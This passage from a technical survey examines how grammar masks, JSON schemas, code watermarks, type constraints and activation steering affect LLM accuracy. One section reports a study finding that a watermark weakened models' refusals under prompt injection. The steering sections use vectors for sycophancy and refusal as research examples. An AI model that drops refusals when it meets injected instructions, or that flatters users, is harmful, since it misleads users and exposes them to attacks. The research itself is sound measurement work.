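| GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9% | 63.4% | 75.8% |
| GSM8K, SmolLM3-3B | 46.7% | 77.1% | 82.8% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 89.2% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7% | 91.9% | 93.9% |
| Last Letter, Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4% | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Last Letter, SmolLM3-3B | 13.9% | 0.2% | 63.4% |
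| Last Letter, Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Last Letter, Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0% | 88.9% | 92.8% |

Matching the prompt to the mask removed most of the gap for Qwen3.5-9B. Its Last Letter scores had a standard deviation of 27 points across prompt versions in January, compared with 0.3 in October, so some of the mismatched prompts must have produced very low scores. A conflict between the instructions and the mask is a good explanation of this model's loss.

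It doesn't explain the results for the two smallest models, which did worse on Last Letter with the matching prompt. The setups also differed in the name of the reasoning field, which was "think_step_by_step" in January and "reason" in October, and the October mask restricted the answer to four letters. Qwen3-1.7B wrote about 142 tokens per reply in January and 73 in October. Models may well show less working in a field called "reason", which suggests a brief justification, than in one called "think_step_by_step", but neither study tested the name on its own.

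In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, about 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the same model's free-form replies, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most, in either direction.

### Leaving room for the reasoning

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested how schema design affects the scores of Claude and GPT models on 100 hard maths problems. Fan requested the format through prompts and the companies' own interfaces, without a grammar mask. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in ordinary text but 17.0% when it had to return only an answer in JSON. With one field for reasoning, it scored 58.7%. A long schema with many nested fields lowered the score to 42.3%.

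The order of the fields matters for the same reason. A model writes JSON from start to finish, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't improve the answer. Both studies by Nguyen's group put the reasoning field first, so their results don't apply to schemas that ask for the answer first.

A long schema can also use up the token limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in ordinary text and 52.5% with the long schema, but 49% of the JSON replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, the score rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points without reaching the limit, so truncation can't explain every loss. The length and detail of the instructions don't fully explain the loss either. When Fan asked for the same information in prose, GPT-4o mini scored 53.7%, compared with 34.3% in JSON.

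Lee and colleagues found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 with a simple schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens, which fits these results. Fan concludes that stronger models have enough spare capacity to handle a complex format, and cites Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 89% with or without JSON. But later runs of Sonnet with the long schema scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, which is possible, but the other conditions stayed stable, so there is only weak evidence that the format doesn't affect Sonnet.

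*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to leave a model room to reason in its output. If a format allows only a fixed, finite set of answers, the model can write only a limited number of tokens, however large the problem is. Each token comes from one pass through a fixed number of layers. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a model limited to so few passes can't solve some problems that it could solve with step-by-step reasoning, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in any given network. The proof doesn't cover a schema with a free-text reasoning field of unlimited length.

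### Reasoning first and formatting later

CRANE, the method Banerjee and colleagues propose, switches the mask on and off during a reply. The model writes freely until it produces an opening delimiter, such as a double angle bracket. The mask then applies until the closing delimiter.

In-Writing, the method from the January paper, switches only once. The model reasons in ordinary text, and when it is about to end the reply, the software makes it add a JSON object with the answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K in which the model has to give a formula instead of a number. Brackets show the average number of tokens where the studies report it.

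| Model | Mask, no reasoning | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% (25) | 26% (129) | 31% (131) | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% (27) | 29% (155) | 38% (159) | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% (36) | 30% (164) | 33% (170) | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% (17) | 21% (251) | 31% (269) | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% (26) | 42% (158) | 45% (159) | 77% |

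CRANE beat unmasked reasoning by 2 to 10 points in all nine models Banerjee and colleagues tested, and it used few extra tokens. Part of the gain came from fewer invalid formulas. Their results also suggest the mask itself did little damage on this task. When the models gave no reasoning, masked accuracy was never more than one point below unmasked accuracy.

In-Writing's large advantage over CRANE is less certain because the two studies scored the formulas differently. Banerjee and colleagues used a program to check whether each formula was equivalent to the reference. Nguyen and colleagues judged theirs by hand and accepted some differences in rounding and division, because they found errors in the reference answers. Some of the advantage may be real, since CRANE's grammar lacked a rounding function that certain problems need. Scoring both sets of replies by the same rules would show how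 much of the advantage remains.

In-Writing usually adds 5 to 20 tokens to a reply, but it depends on applying the mask at the right moment. In an early version, an opening brace could also trigger the mask. Mathematical notation often contains braces, so this could cut the reasoning short, a failure called premature triggering. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% with this version and 93.4% when only the end of the reply could trigger the mask. Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% with both versions.

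The model can also copy its own answer wrongly. In one reply, the reasoning ended with $52,500 but the JSON contained "52". Such errors seem rare. On GSM8K, at most 1.9% of answers were right when a second model extracted them from the text but wrong under In-Writing, while the reverse was true of 1.2% to 2.8%.

The alternative to a single formatted reply is to let the model answer freely and then ask for the answer again in the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this two-pass method significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them in only 2. The method roughly doubles token use, and the second pass can still fail. With one LaTeX prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 36 points lower on ZebraLogic after two passes than in ordinary text.

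Hidden reasoning before a formatted reply improved results in 43 combinations but worsened them in 11. Models that reason this way by default may therefore lose less performance to a required format than the results above suggest, provided the mask starts only after the hidden reasoning ends.

These results apply to formats that change only how an answer looks. When a grammar describes a programming language, the mask can also prevent errors that would stop the program from running.

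## Testing whether generated code still works

Syntax rules determine many of the tokens in a program, so a model can predict them with near certainty. *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (2025) gives two Python examples in which one wrong token breaks a program: writing "func" instead of "def" at the start of a function, and replacing the string "active" with the keyword "class".

Benchmark programs are also short. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that human solutions average only 57 tokens across HumanEval, MBPP and the data-science tasks in DS-1000. Such short programs leave few free choices of token, so a watermark needs a strong setting to be detected reliably.

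### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a function should check that every number in a list is below a limit, and return false if it finds one greater than or equal to the limit. If a bracket is missing, the program doesn't parse, which means the computer can't work out its structure. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, it parses but doesn't compile in a language such as TypeScript, which checks names and types (kinds of value, such as numbers or text) before the program runs. If the program has ">" where it needs ">=", it runs but wrongly returns true when the largest number in the list equals the limit. Tests without such a list would miss the error.

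A tester should count these failures separately because they need different remedies. A grammar can prevent the missing bracket but not the wrong comparison. The tester should also count programs that the model never finished separately, or they will look like parsing errors. Pass@1, the share of programs that pass all the tests on a single attempt, combines all these failures in one number.

In Python, a call to an undefined function normally parses and fails only when that line runs. Lee and colleagues show a watermark changing "return sum" to "return mean" and call the result a syntax error, but a call to "mean" would normally cause a run-time error, and only if no function with that name exists.

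### Skipping the positions where the model is sure

SWEET, the method Lee and colleagues propose, applies the green-list watermark KGW only where the model is uncertain:

1. The model calculates the next-token distribution as usual.
2. The program calculates its entropy, H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), which is 0 if one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.
3. If H is no higher than a threshold, the program leaves the logits alone.
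4. If H is above the threshold, the program adds δ to the logits of the green tokens.
5. The detector recalculates the entropies, ignores every token below the threshold and counts the green tokens among the rest.

Counting only the free tokens makes the watermark easier to detect. Suppose half the vocabulary is green. A program has 75 forced tokens, half of them green by chance, and 25 free tokens, 20 of them green. Counting all 100 tokens gives about 57.5 green ones, 1.5 standard deviations above the expected 50. Counting only the free tokens gives 20 green ones, 3 standard deviations above the expected 12.5.

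Lee and colleagues used an entropy threshold of 1.2 in their main comparison. A choice between only two tokens has an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.69 (1 if measured in bits), so SWEET would not watermark a choice between only ">" and ">=".

They tested both watermarks on StarCoder, an open model for code. The table shows two settings for each. The mild setting had the best detection among those that kept about 90% of the pass rate of unwatermarked code. The strong setting had the highest pass rate among those where the detector had at least a 90% chance of scoring a watermarked program above a human one. The "caught" columns show detection rates at a false alarm rate of up to 5%.

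| Benchmark (pass@1 without watermark) | Watermark | Pass@1, mild | Caught, mild | Pass@1, strong | Caught, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (33.4%) | KGW | 29.6% | 40.2% | 25.3% | 65.2% |
| HumanEval (33.4%) | SWEET | 32.6% | 83.5% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP (37.8%) | KGW | 34.5% | 17.8% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| MBPP (37.8%) | SWEET | 33.8% | 59.0% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
| DS-1000 (26.3%) | KGW | 23.9% | 15.2% | 8.6% | 79.3% |
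| DS-1000 (26.3%) | SWEET | 23.7% | 38.4% | 18.8% | 64.9% |

The mild settings give the fairer comparison on MBPP and DS-1000. At those settings, the two watermarks had nearly equal pass rates, and SWEET was two to three times as easy to detect. The strong settings exaggerate SWEET's advantage on both benchmarks because KGW was easier to detect at those settings. Lee and colleagues also chose the settings using results on the same problems, which inflates the scores of both methods.

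SWEET's detector needs the original model, or a similar one, to recalculate the entropies. In the main tests it also used the original prompt, which is rarely available in practice. When general-purpose prompts replaced the original, SWEET's detection was worse but still better than KGW's.

SWEET succeeds partly because a large share of the high-entropy tokens it watermarks are in variable names, as Lee and colleagues found, and any name works if it is used consistently. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that deleting the comments, which don't affect what a program does, makes SWEET's watermark much harder to detect. A watermark in names and comments does little damage to the code but is easy to remove.

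### Watermarks that follow the syntax

Entropy measures only the model's uncertainty about a token, so newer methods also take into account what the token does in the program. According to *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), STONE doesn't watermark tokens that are critical to the syntax.

*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) instead limits the boost at some of these tokens. Its watermark normally adds 4 to the logits of favoured tokens. It adds less when the model's top choice is a keyword, operator or piece of spacing that isn't favoured and that leads the best favoured token by between 2 and 4. The reduced boost keeps the top choice just ahead.

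This protects the syntax fully only when the model always takes the most probable token. For example, if the right operator's logit is 3 higher than a wrong one's, so that their probabilities are 95% and 5%, a model that samples at random would choose the wrong operator 73% of the time with the full boost and almost 50% of the time with the reduced boost.

Xu and colleagues compared SynMark with four other watermarks that hide an 8-bit message, which could identify the user or the model version. The table shows their pass@1 scores on HumanEval.

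| Watermark | OpenCoder-1.5B | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 22.0% | 34.8% |
| SynMark | 37.0% | 19.7% | 27.0% |
| CredID | 26.8% | 7.3% | 16.5% |
| XMark | 25.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| MPAC | 23.8% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| CodeIP | 26.8% | 6.1% | 2.4% |

SynMark did the least damage and had the most accurate message recovery on all three models, so a weaker signal doesn't explain its advantage. It still lowered DeepSeek-Coder's pass rate by nearly 8 points. CodeIP also uses grammar, yet it cut that model's pass rate by more than nine-tenths, so a "syntax-aware" watermark isn't necessarily safe. It is unclear how much the reduced boost contributed to SynMark's result. OpenCoder's pass rate fell to 25.6% when Xu and colleagues removed it, but they also replaced the method that assigns parts of the message to positions.

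In *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, Yu, Liu and Li (2026) use a grammar to find which tokens could legally come next and boost only the green ones among them. They give names and literal values, where the models' entropy was higher, a larger boost than keywords and operators. They report a better trade-off between pass rate and detection than earlier methods. But the grammar can't rule out a legal token that is wrong for the task, so ">" can still get a boost where the program needs ">=".

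*WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) ranks the tokens by probability and assigns them alternately to two groups, so the top two are never in the same group. When entropy is low, it almost always boosts the group that contains the top token. This should protect forced tokens and may even remove some errors, but it also makes the output less varied, much as a lower temperature would. The paper evaluates the method on MBPP+, which has about 100 tests for each of its 378 problems and so catches more subtle errors than a small set of tests would.

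An operator can also watermark code after the model has finished it, by making controlled changes that don't affect what the code does. *RoCoMark* (2026) reports that such methods keep substantially more programs working than watermarks applied during generation. The program that adds the watermark has the complete code, so it can also rerun the tests.

### Does Claude's watermark affect its code?

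Anthropic says its watermark can affect arbitrary choices in code, such as the wording of comments, but that "by definition, it will have a negligible effect on the actual code produced". The company bases this claim on how the watermark works and gives no results from a code benchmark.

The published two-candidate version of SynthID-Text still runs its tournament at positions where only one token works, but the tournament rarely changes the result. If the right token has a probability of 99.9%, then on average over keys, a watermarked run and an independent unmarked run will choose different tokens at about 0.2% of such positions, and each will be wrong in half of those cases.

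A 57-token program with this probability at every token has a 94% chance of getting every token right, with or without the tournament. KGW with δ = 2 raises the average error to 0.24%, which would reduce that chance to 87%.

Anthropic's "by definition" is still too strong, because the choice between likely tokens in code isn't always arbitrary. For example, a model may give both ">" and ">=" substantial probability when only one is correct. The watermark key can then determine whether a particular program works, although it doesn't lower the average success rate.

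Lee and colleagues provide some evidence from another distortion-free watermark, EXP-Edit, which takes its random numbers from a secret sequence. Across five benchmarks, including C++ and Java, its pass@1 averaged 0.1 points below that of unwatermarked code. But the model ran at a low temperature, which left so few choices between tokens that the detector performed close to chance, catching only 2% to 9% of watermarked programs at a false alarm rate of up to 5%.

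With the temperature raised to 1.0 and top-p turned off, the detector caught between 33% and 51% of the watermarked programs. EXP-Edit's pass rates then averaged 0.2 points above those of unmarked code generated with the same settings. The higher temperature had a much larger effect, cutting the unmarked pass rate on HumanEval from 33.4% to 18.3%. Comparing the watermarked high-temperature programs with unmarked ones generated at the original settings would have made the watermark appear to lower the pass rate by 14 points.

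These results and TextSeal's repeated runs on HumanEval and MBPP support Anthropic's claim for a single attempt, provided that Anthropic's unpublished settings preserve the distribution. They don't cover a programmer who asks for ten attempts under one key, where the programs may be less varied.

### Forcing a program to compile

A grammar mask can stop a model from writing code that doesn't parse, but such errors are now rare. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that only about 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript programs from six open models were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, so they built a constraint that also checks types.

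After each proposed token, the software checks whether the unfinished program can still be completed with correct types. If not, it rejects the token and samples another. For example, one model began to pass "num", a variable holding a number, to a function that accepts only text. The software searched for operations that convert a number to text and permitted ".toString()", which the model then generated.

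On HumanEval, the constraint cut compilation errors by about three-quarters, whereas a perfect grammar mask would have removed only 9%. The number of correct programs rose much less in some models than in others. Each model wrote 636 programs. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, compilation errors fell from 103 to 44, but only about 7 more programs passed the tests. For Qwen2.5 32B, errors fell from 17 to 2 and about 14 more passed. This is probably because the larger model's errors were small mistakes in otherwise sound solutions, while the smaller model's programs often would have failed the tests even after the errors were fixed.

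However, the experiment could not have shown harm. The software supports only part of TypeScript, so to imitate a complete version, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and used the constraint only to regenerate the rest. Since a program that doesn't compile can't pass the tests, the pass rate could only stay the same or rise. Regenerating the failed programs also gave the model a second attempt, which might have fixed some of them even without the constraint.

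In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same constraint to the same six models but left it on for every program. They generated ten programs for each problem under each condition, each limited to 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. The table shows the results for HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model | Compiles, no constraint | Compiles, constraint | Passes tests, no constraint | Passes tests, constraint |
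|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% | 90.7% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.6% | 92.7% | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98.3% | 94.6% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 98.3% | 95.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% | 94.9% | 50.3% | 46.5% |

All six models solved fewer problems with the constraint. CodeLlama is the clearest example of why compilation is a poor substitute for running the tests, because more of its programs compiled but fewer were correct.

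Four models also produced fewer programs that compiled, even though the constraint is meant to prevent compilation errors. It guarantees correct types only if the model finishes the program. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the lower pass rates to programs that hit the time or token limit. For Qwen2.5, though, only 3.5% of programs did, too few to explain a 10-point loss. Crashes in the constraint software seem to account for about another 3 points. The share of programs that compiled but gave wrong results also rose, from 15.8% to 18.6%.

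The underlying problem is that the constraint rejects valid programs. For instance, it doesn't allow a call to a function that the program defines later. In one task about palindromes, the model began to write "isPalindrome", a function it had not yet defined. The constraint blocked the name after "is", so the model completed it as "isNaN", an existing function that checks for something unrelated. The program compiled but was wrong. Biagiola and colleagues checked 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had generated without the constraint, all of which compiled. The constraint software rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

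Nguyen and colleagues' proof that a mask can't lower strict accuracy doesn't apply here, because it covers only replies that the mask permits and this constraint forbids some correct ones. Before using a constraint, a developer can run working programs through it and count how many it rejects.

To test whether a complete constraint would do better, Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format, and used a grammar that accepts every file with valid syntax. The share of Gemma 2 2B's files that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 32B gained only 1 point. The newer Qwen3-Coder-Next stayed at 62.5% because it made almost no syntax errors in the files it finished.

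Forbidding the optional space before an equals sign cut Qwen3-Coder-Next's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, and 97% of its files hit the time or token limit. Forbidding comments had no effect. A restriction that looks trivial to a programmer can therefore be very harmful if the model almost always writes the forbidden token.

Training can reduce the mismatch. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 32B for writing programs that the type constraint accepts, which raised its constrained pass rate on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%. It still scored higher without the constraint, at 82.0%. The gain may be smaller on new problems, because some of the training problems came from the same benchmark.

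None of these experiments tested activation steering, which has no built-in protection for tokens that must be exactly right. Suppose a steering vector raises the logit of a wrong token by 1 relative to the right one throughout a program. A 0.1% chance of error per token becomes 0.27%, and the chance of getting 57 tokens right falls from 94% to 86%. Whether a real vector does this depends on the model and the task, so testers have to run the programs to find out.

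### Watermarks and tool calls

AI agents act through tool calls, in which the model names a program to run and supplies its inputs. One wrong token can make a call fail, as it can with code, and even a correctly formatted call can send a message to the wrong person.

In September 2026, Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* tested SynthID-Text in its distortion-free configuration on six models. Lasso found that the watermark changed whether tool calls were correct. It also weakened refusals under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The effects varied by model and watermark key. On some models, the watermark changed more results than changing the temperature did.

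Lasso sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding such risks. But its study usefully reports both the net change in performance and how often watermarked and unmarked runs disagree.

If a model makes the right call 90% of the time, two independent unmarked runs will differ in correctness on 18% of requests, so a second unmarked run is a better baseline than a run at a different temperature. The weakened refusals would be more worrying than this disagreement if they remained after averaging over many keys, because a watermark that preserves the model's output distribution shouldn't cause that.

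Tool calls, however, may be unusually sensitive to the choice of watermarking key. In a fixed format, the four tokens that SynthID-Text hashes before the tool's name may be the same in every request. The same keyed scores would then influence the choice of tool each time, much as a fixed "Answer:" influenced the choice between "Yes" and "No" under KGW. Masking repeated contexts within each response wouldn't prevent this, because the context repeats across responses.

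Suppose that, for a certain kind of request, a model gives the right tool a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%. Without a watermark, it picks the wrong tool in about 10% of calls. After 30 tournament rounds with a fixed key and context, about 90% of keys would almost eliminate the error, while the other 10% would make the model pick the wrong tool for most of these requests. The average error rate over keys would still be 10%, but an operator with one of the bad keys would see the agent fail repeatedly at the same task.

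## Measuring what activation steering costs in accuracy

Researchers can work out by hand how a watermark or a format mask changes a token's probability, but not how steering a middle layer does. They therefore have to measure how much steering reduces accuracy, and the result for one model, layer or steering strength may not hold for another.

### Building a steering vector

A common method is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Suppose we want a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. We write a question in which the user claims that 91 is prime, then add an answer that agrees to one copy and an answer that disagrees to another. The model processes both copies, and we record its activations at the answer in a chosen layer. Over N such pairs, the vector is the average difference:

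v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ comes from the agreeing copy and h⁻ from the other. The two copies share a question, so most of what the activations encode about prime numbers cancels. Any other consistent difference stays in the vector, however. If the agreeing answer were always option A, the vector would partly encode the letter A.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, using 204 to 900 pairs for each. The study covered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To find the best layer, Raj tried every one at steering strengths (α) of 1 and −1, then tested the nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

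The tester also has to choose the token positions at which to add the vector. Raj added it from the start of the answer onwards. Some other researchers also add it to the prompt, which changes how the model processes the question.

Activations differ in size between layers, so Raj also reports relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation in that layer.

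### Too weak and too strong

In the earlier prime-number example, a vector for agreeableness raises the logit of "Yes" by α and that of "Well" by α/2, and lowers that of "No" by α. At α = 0.1, the probability of "Yes" rises only from 13.6% to 15.1%, which a small test would miss. At temperature 0, every reply opens with "Let" until α reaches 1.5, and above that every reply opens with "Yes", the wrong answer. A sweep that tests only a few values of α could therefore show no visible effect at one value and a large effect at the next.

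The later layers were trained on the activations that ordinary text produces, and a long enough steering vector pushes the activations outside that range. In these models each layer first rescales its input to a standard size, so the activation's direction matters more than its length. Adding a perpendicular vector a fifth as long as the activation turns the activation by 11 degrees, and adding one of equal length turns it by 45 degrees. A vector five times as long turns it by 79 degrees, and the next layer then receives mostly the steering vector, whatever the question was.

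*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how steering strength affects a model's preference for the steered trait and its ability to do the task. It uses pairs of good answers that differ only in that trait, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. The pair's total probability measures how well the model still does the task, and the positive review's share of that total measures the preference for positive. For example, if the model gives the positive review a probability of 3% and the negative one 1%, the total is 4% and the preference is 75%. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, the preference rises to 90% but the total falls to 1%.

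In their experiments, preference grew steadily with steering strength, then levelled off. The task measure was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. They explain the fall by activations leaving the region the model normally uses, and curves based on this idea fit their data well. The fit supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because other mechanisms could produce similar curves.

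### Setting a limit on the loss

Raj set the maximum acceptable loss of accuracy in advance, at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, on three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a passage). A steering strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three. Raj chose the qualifying strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, then tested it on new questions without further adjustment.

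Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour) gave 56 cases for each limit.

| Tolerated loss | Cases with a usable strength | Passed on new data, behaviour and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

On average, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 points on the selection data and 12.4 on the new data. Its effect on accuracy was less consistent. Of the 24 strengths chosen under the 1-point accuracy limit, 23 still changed the behaviour on the new data, but only 9 met the limit again. Some strengths that only just met the limit the first time will have done so by luck, so the second test needs new questions.

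The strict limit was also hard to meet with so few questions. If steering changes 5% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse, the 95% interval is about ±1.1 points. A strength that caused no loss would then fail, a problem Raj acknowledges. The 37.5% therefore doesn't show that the other 15 settings lowered accuracy by more than a point.

### Is the effect specific to the vector?

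Any large enough disturbance might change a model's answers. Raj therefore compared the 109 distinct settings that the procedure had chosen with three kinds of control, using 20 control vectors of each kind per setting:

- Random vectors with the same length as the real one.
- Vectors built from the same pairs after randomly swapping the "agree" and "disagree" labels in about half of them.
- Random vectors scaled to change the next-token distribution on unrelated prompts by the same amount as the real one.

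The table shows how far each kind moved the behaviour in the intended direction. The last column gives the share of settings in which the real vector did better than about 97.5% of the controls.

| Vector | Average effect | Real vector clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 12.4 points | |
| Random, equal length | 0.1 points | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 72% |
| Random, equal output shift | 0.3 points | 84% |

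The real vectors clearly carry information about the behaviour. Vectors computed from shuffled labels are the hardest control to beat, probably because they can still point partly towards or away from the behaviour. These effects cancel out in the average but widen the spread.

These controls compare behaviour, not accuracy. A tester would have to run MMLU with the control vectors too to find out whether a loss on it comes from the trait itself or from disturbing the activations in general.

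### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

At the steering strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear loss individually. The average is more informative than any single setting, but Raj tested every setting on the same 64 problems, so the result needs repeating on a larger set.

A larger loss on GSM8K would make sense, because small risks of error add up over a long maths solution, while the protected benchmarks only require the model to choose among given answers.

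The target behaviour should be tested in free text as well as with multiple-choice questions. In Raj's tests, a second model rated open-ended replies from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as expected, scoring 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination, however, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. A few replies from Llama 3.1 never ended, a failure that multiple-choice questions can't reveal.

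### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and disclosing uncertainty, and found working steering vectors for 47 to 52 of them in each of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model on 96 prompts at five strengths, all within a range in which the text stayed fluent, with four replies per strength. Another model then scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

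Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 pairs for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence that steering has changed only the behaviour it targeted.

The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

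This undermines the common shortcut of comparing two vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. The similarity of A to B equals that of B to A, so it can't predict opposite effects. Even the best of several versions of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Ong and colleagues instead forecast side effects from unsteered text, in three steps:

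1. They fit a linear map, W, that predicts activations in a later layer from those in the layer where steering acts.
2. For each behaviour j, they train a probe, r(j), that estimates the behaviour's score from the later layer's activations.
3. They carry the steering vector v(i) through the map and take its product with the probe: forecast = ⟨W v(i), r(j)⟩.

The vector that causes a behaviour differs from the probe that recognises it, so swapping the two behaviours can change the forecast. Among the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at predicting size, and a behaviour's general sensitivity to steering identified the largest effects better than the method did.

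A forecast like this can help a tester choose which behaviours to check first, but the tester still has to check them. The scores also depend on the judge. A second judge model ranked replies very similarly, but a human rater's rankings met the study's standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

None of the 67 scores measures accuracy directly, but a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64% of the variation in the results. A steering vector meant for something else could therefore lower accuracy by making the model show less of its working.

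### Would a prompt do the same job?

Developers can often get a behaviour by prompting for it instead of steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making two Gemma 2 models express a given concept in their replies, including prompts and further training. No activation steering method made replies express the concept more strongly than a tailored prompt did without also causing more side effects overall. This held under nearly all the weightings of side effects tested.

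The table shows results for the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, on three scales from 0 to 2. Difference of means is the calculation behind CAA. A-PSR instead trains its vectors and varies their strength from token to token.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
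| Shuffled-label control | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The choice of layer may partly explain the poor result for difference of means. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller one and later than any layer Raj selected. But layer choice can't explain the whole result, because the prompt also had the better trade-off in the larger model, where layer 20 is near the middle.

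Some weak vectors raised MMLU scores in the smaller model. Reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the concept and wasn't a general benefit of small disturbances. Running the reversed vector tests any surprising improvement with little extra compute.

### How much benchmark scores change

Published accuracy losses range from almost nothing to more than 10 points. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) builds vectors for character traits by contrasting replies that show a trait with replies that don't. Subtracting such a vector during generation weakened an unwanted trait, but MMLU scores tended to fall as the steering strength grew.

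*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes accuracy on MMLU and on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA as virtually unchanged, with differences typically below 5 points. Most of its results fit that description, but the largest changes include one of 8.5 points and one of 12.3, the latter from an unsteered score of 46.1%. The average change can be much smaller than the change for the particular model and vector a developer plans to use.

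The loss in accuracy can also depend on the trait being steered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested one method that steered Llama-3.3-70B only where its activations fell on the wrong side of a boundary. Steering towards compassion largely preserved the model's abilities, but steering towards honesty cut its MMLU score by 16 points. Activations from neutral text fell on the "dishonest" side of the boundary, so the method kept correcting text that needed no correction.

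### Limiting the shift in output

Instead of choosing α directly, an operator can limit how far steering moves the next-token distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where p is the original distribution and q the steered one. It is zero when they are identical. In the prime-number example, the agreeableness vector at α = 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.18.

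Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, derive a safe strength from such a limit. They prove that the divergence is at most a quarter of the squared length of the change in the logits. If one unit of steering moves the logits by a distance a, and the movement stays proportional to strength, a limit of ε allows

α = 2√ε / a.

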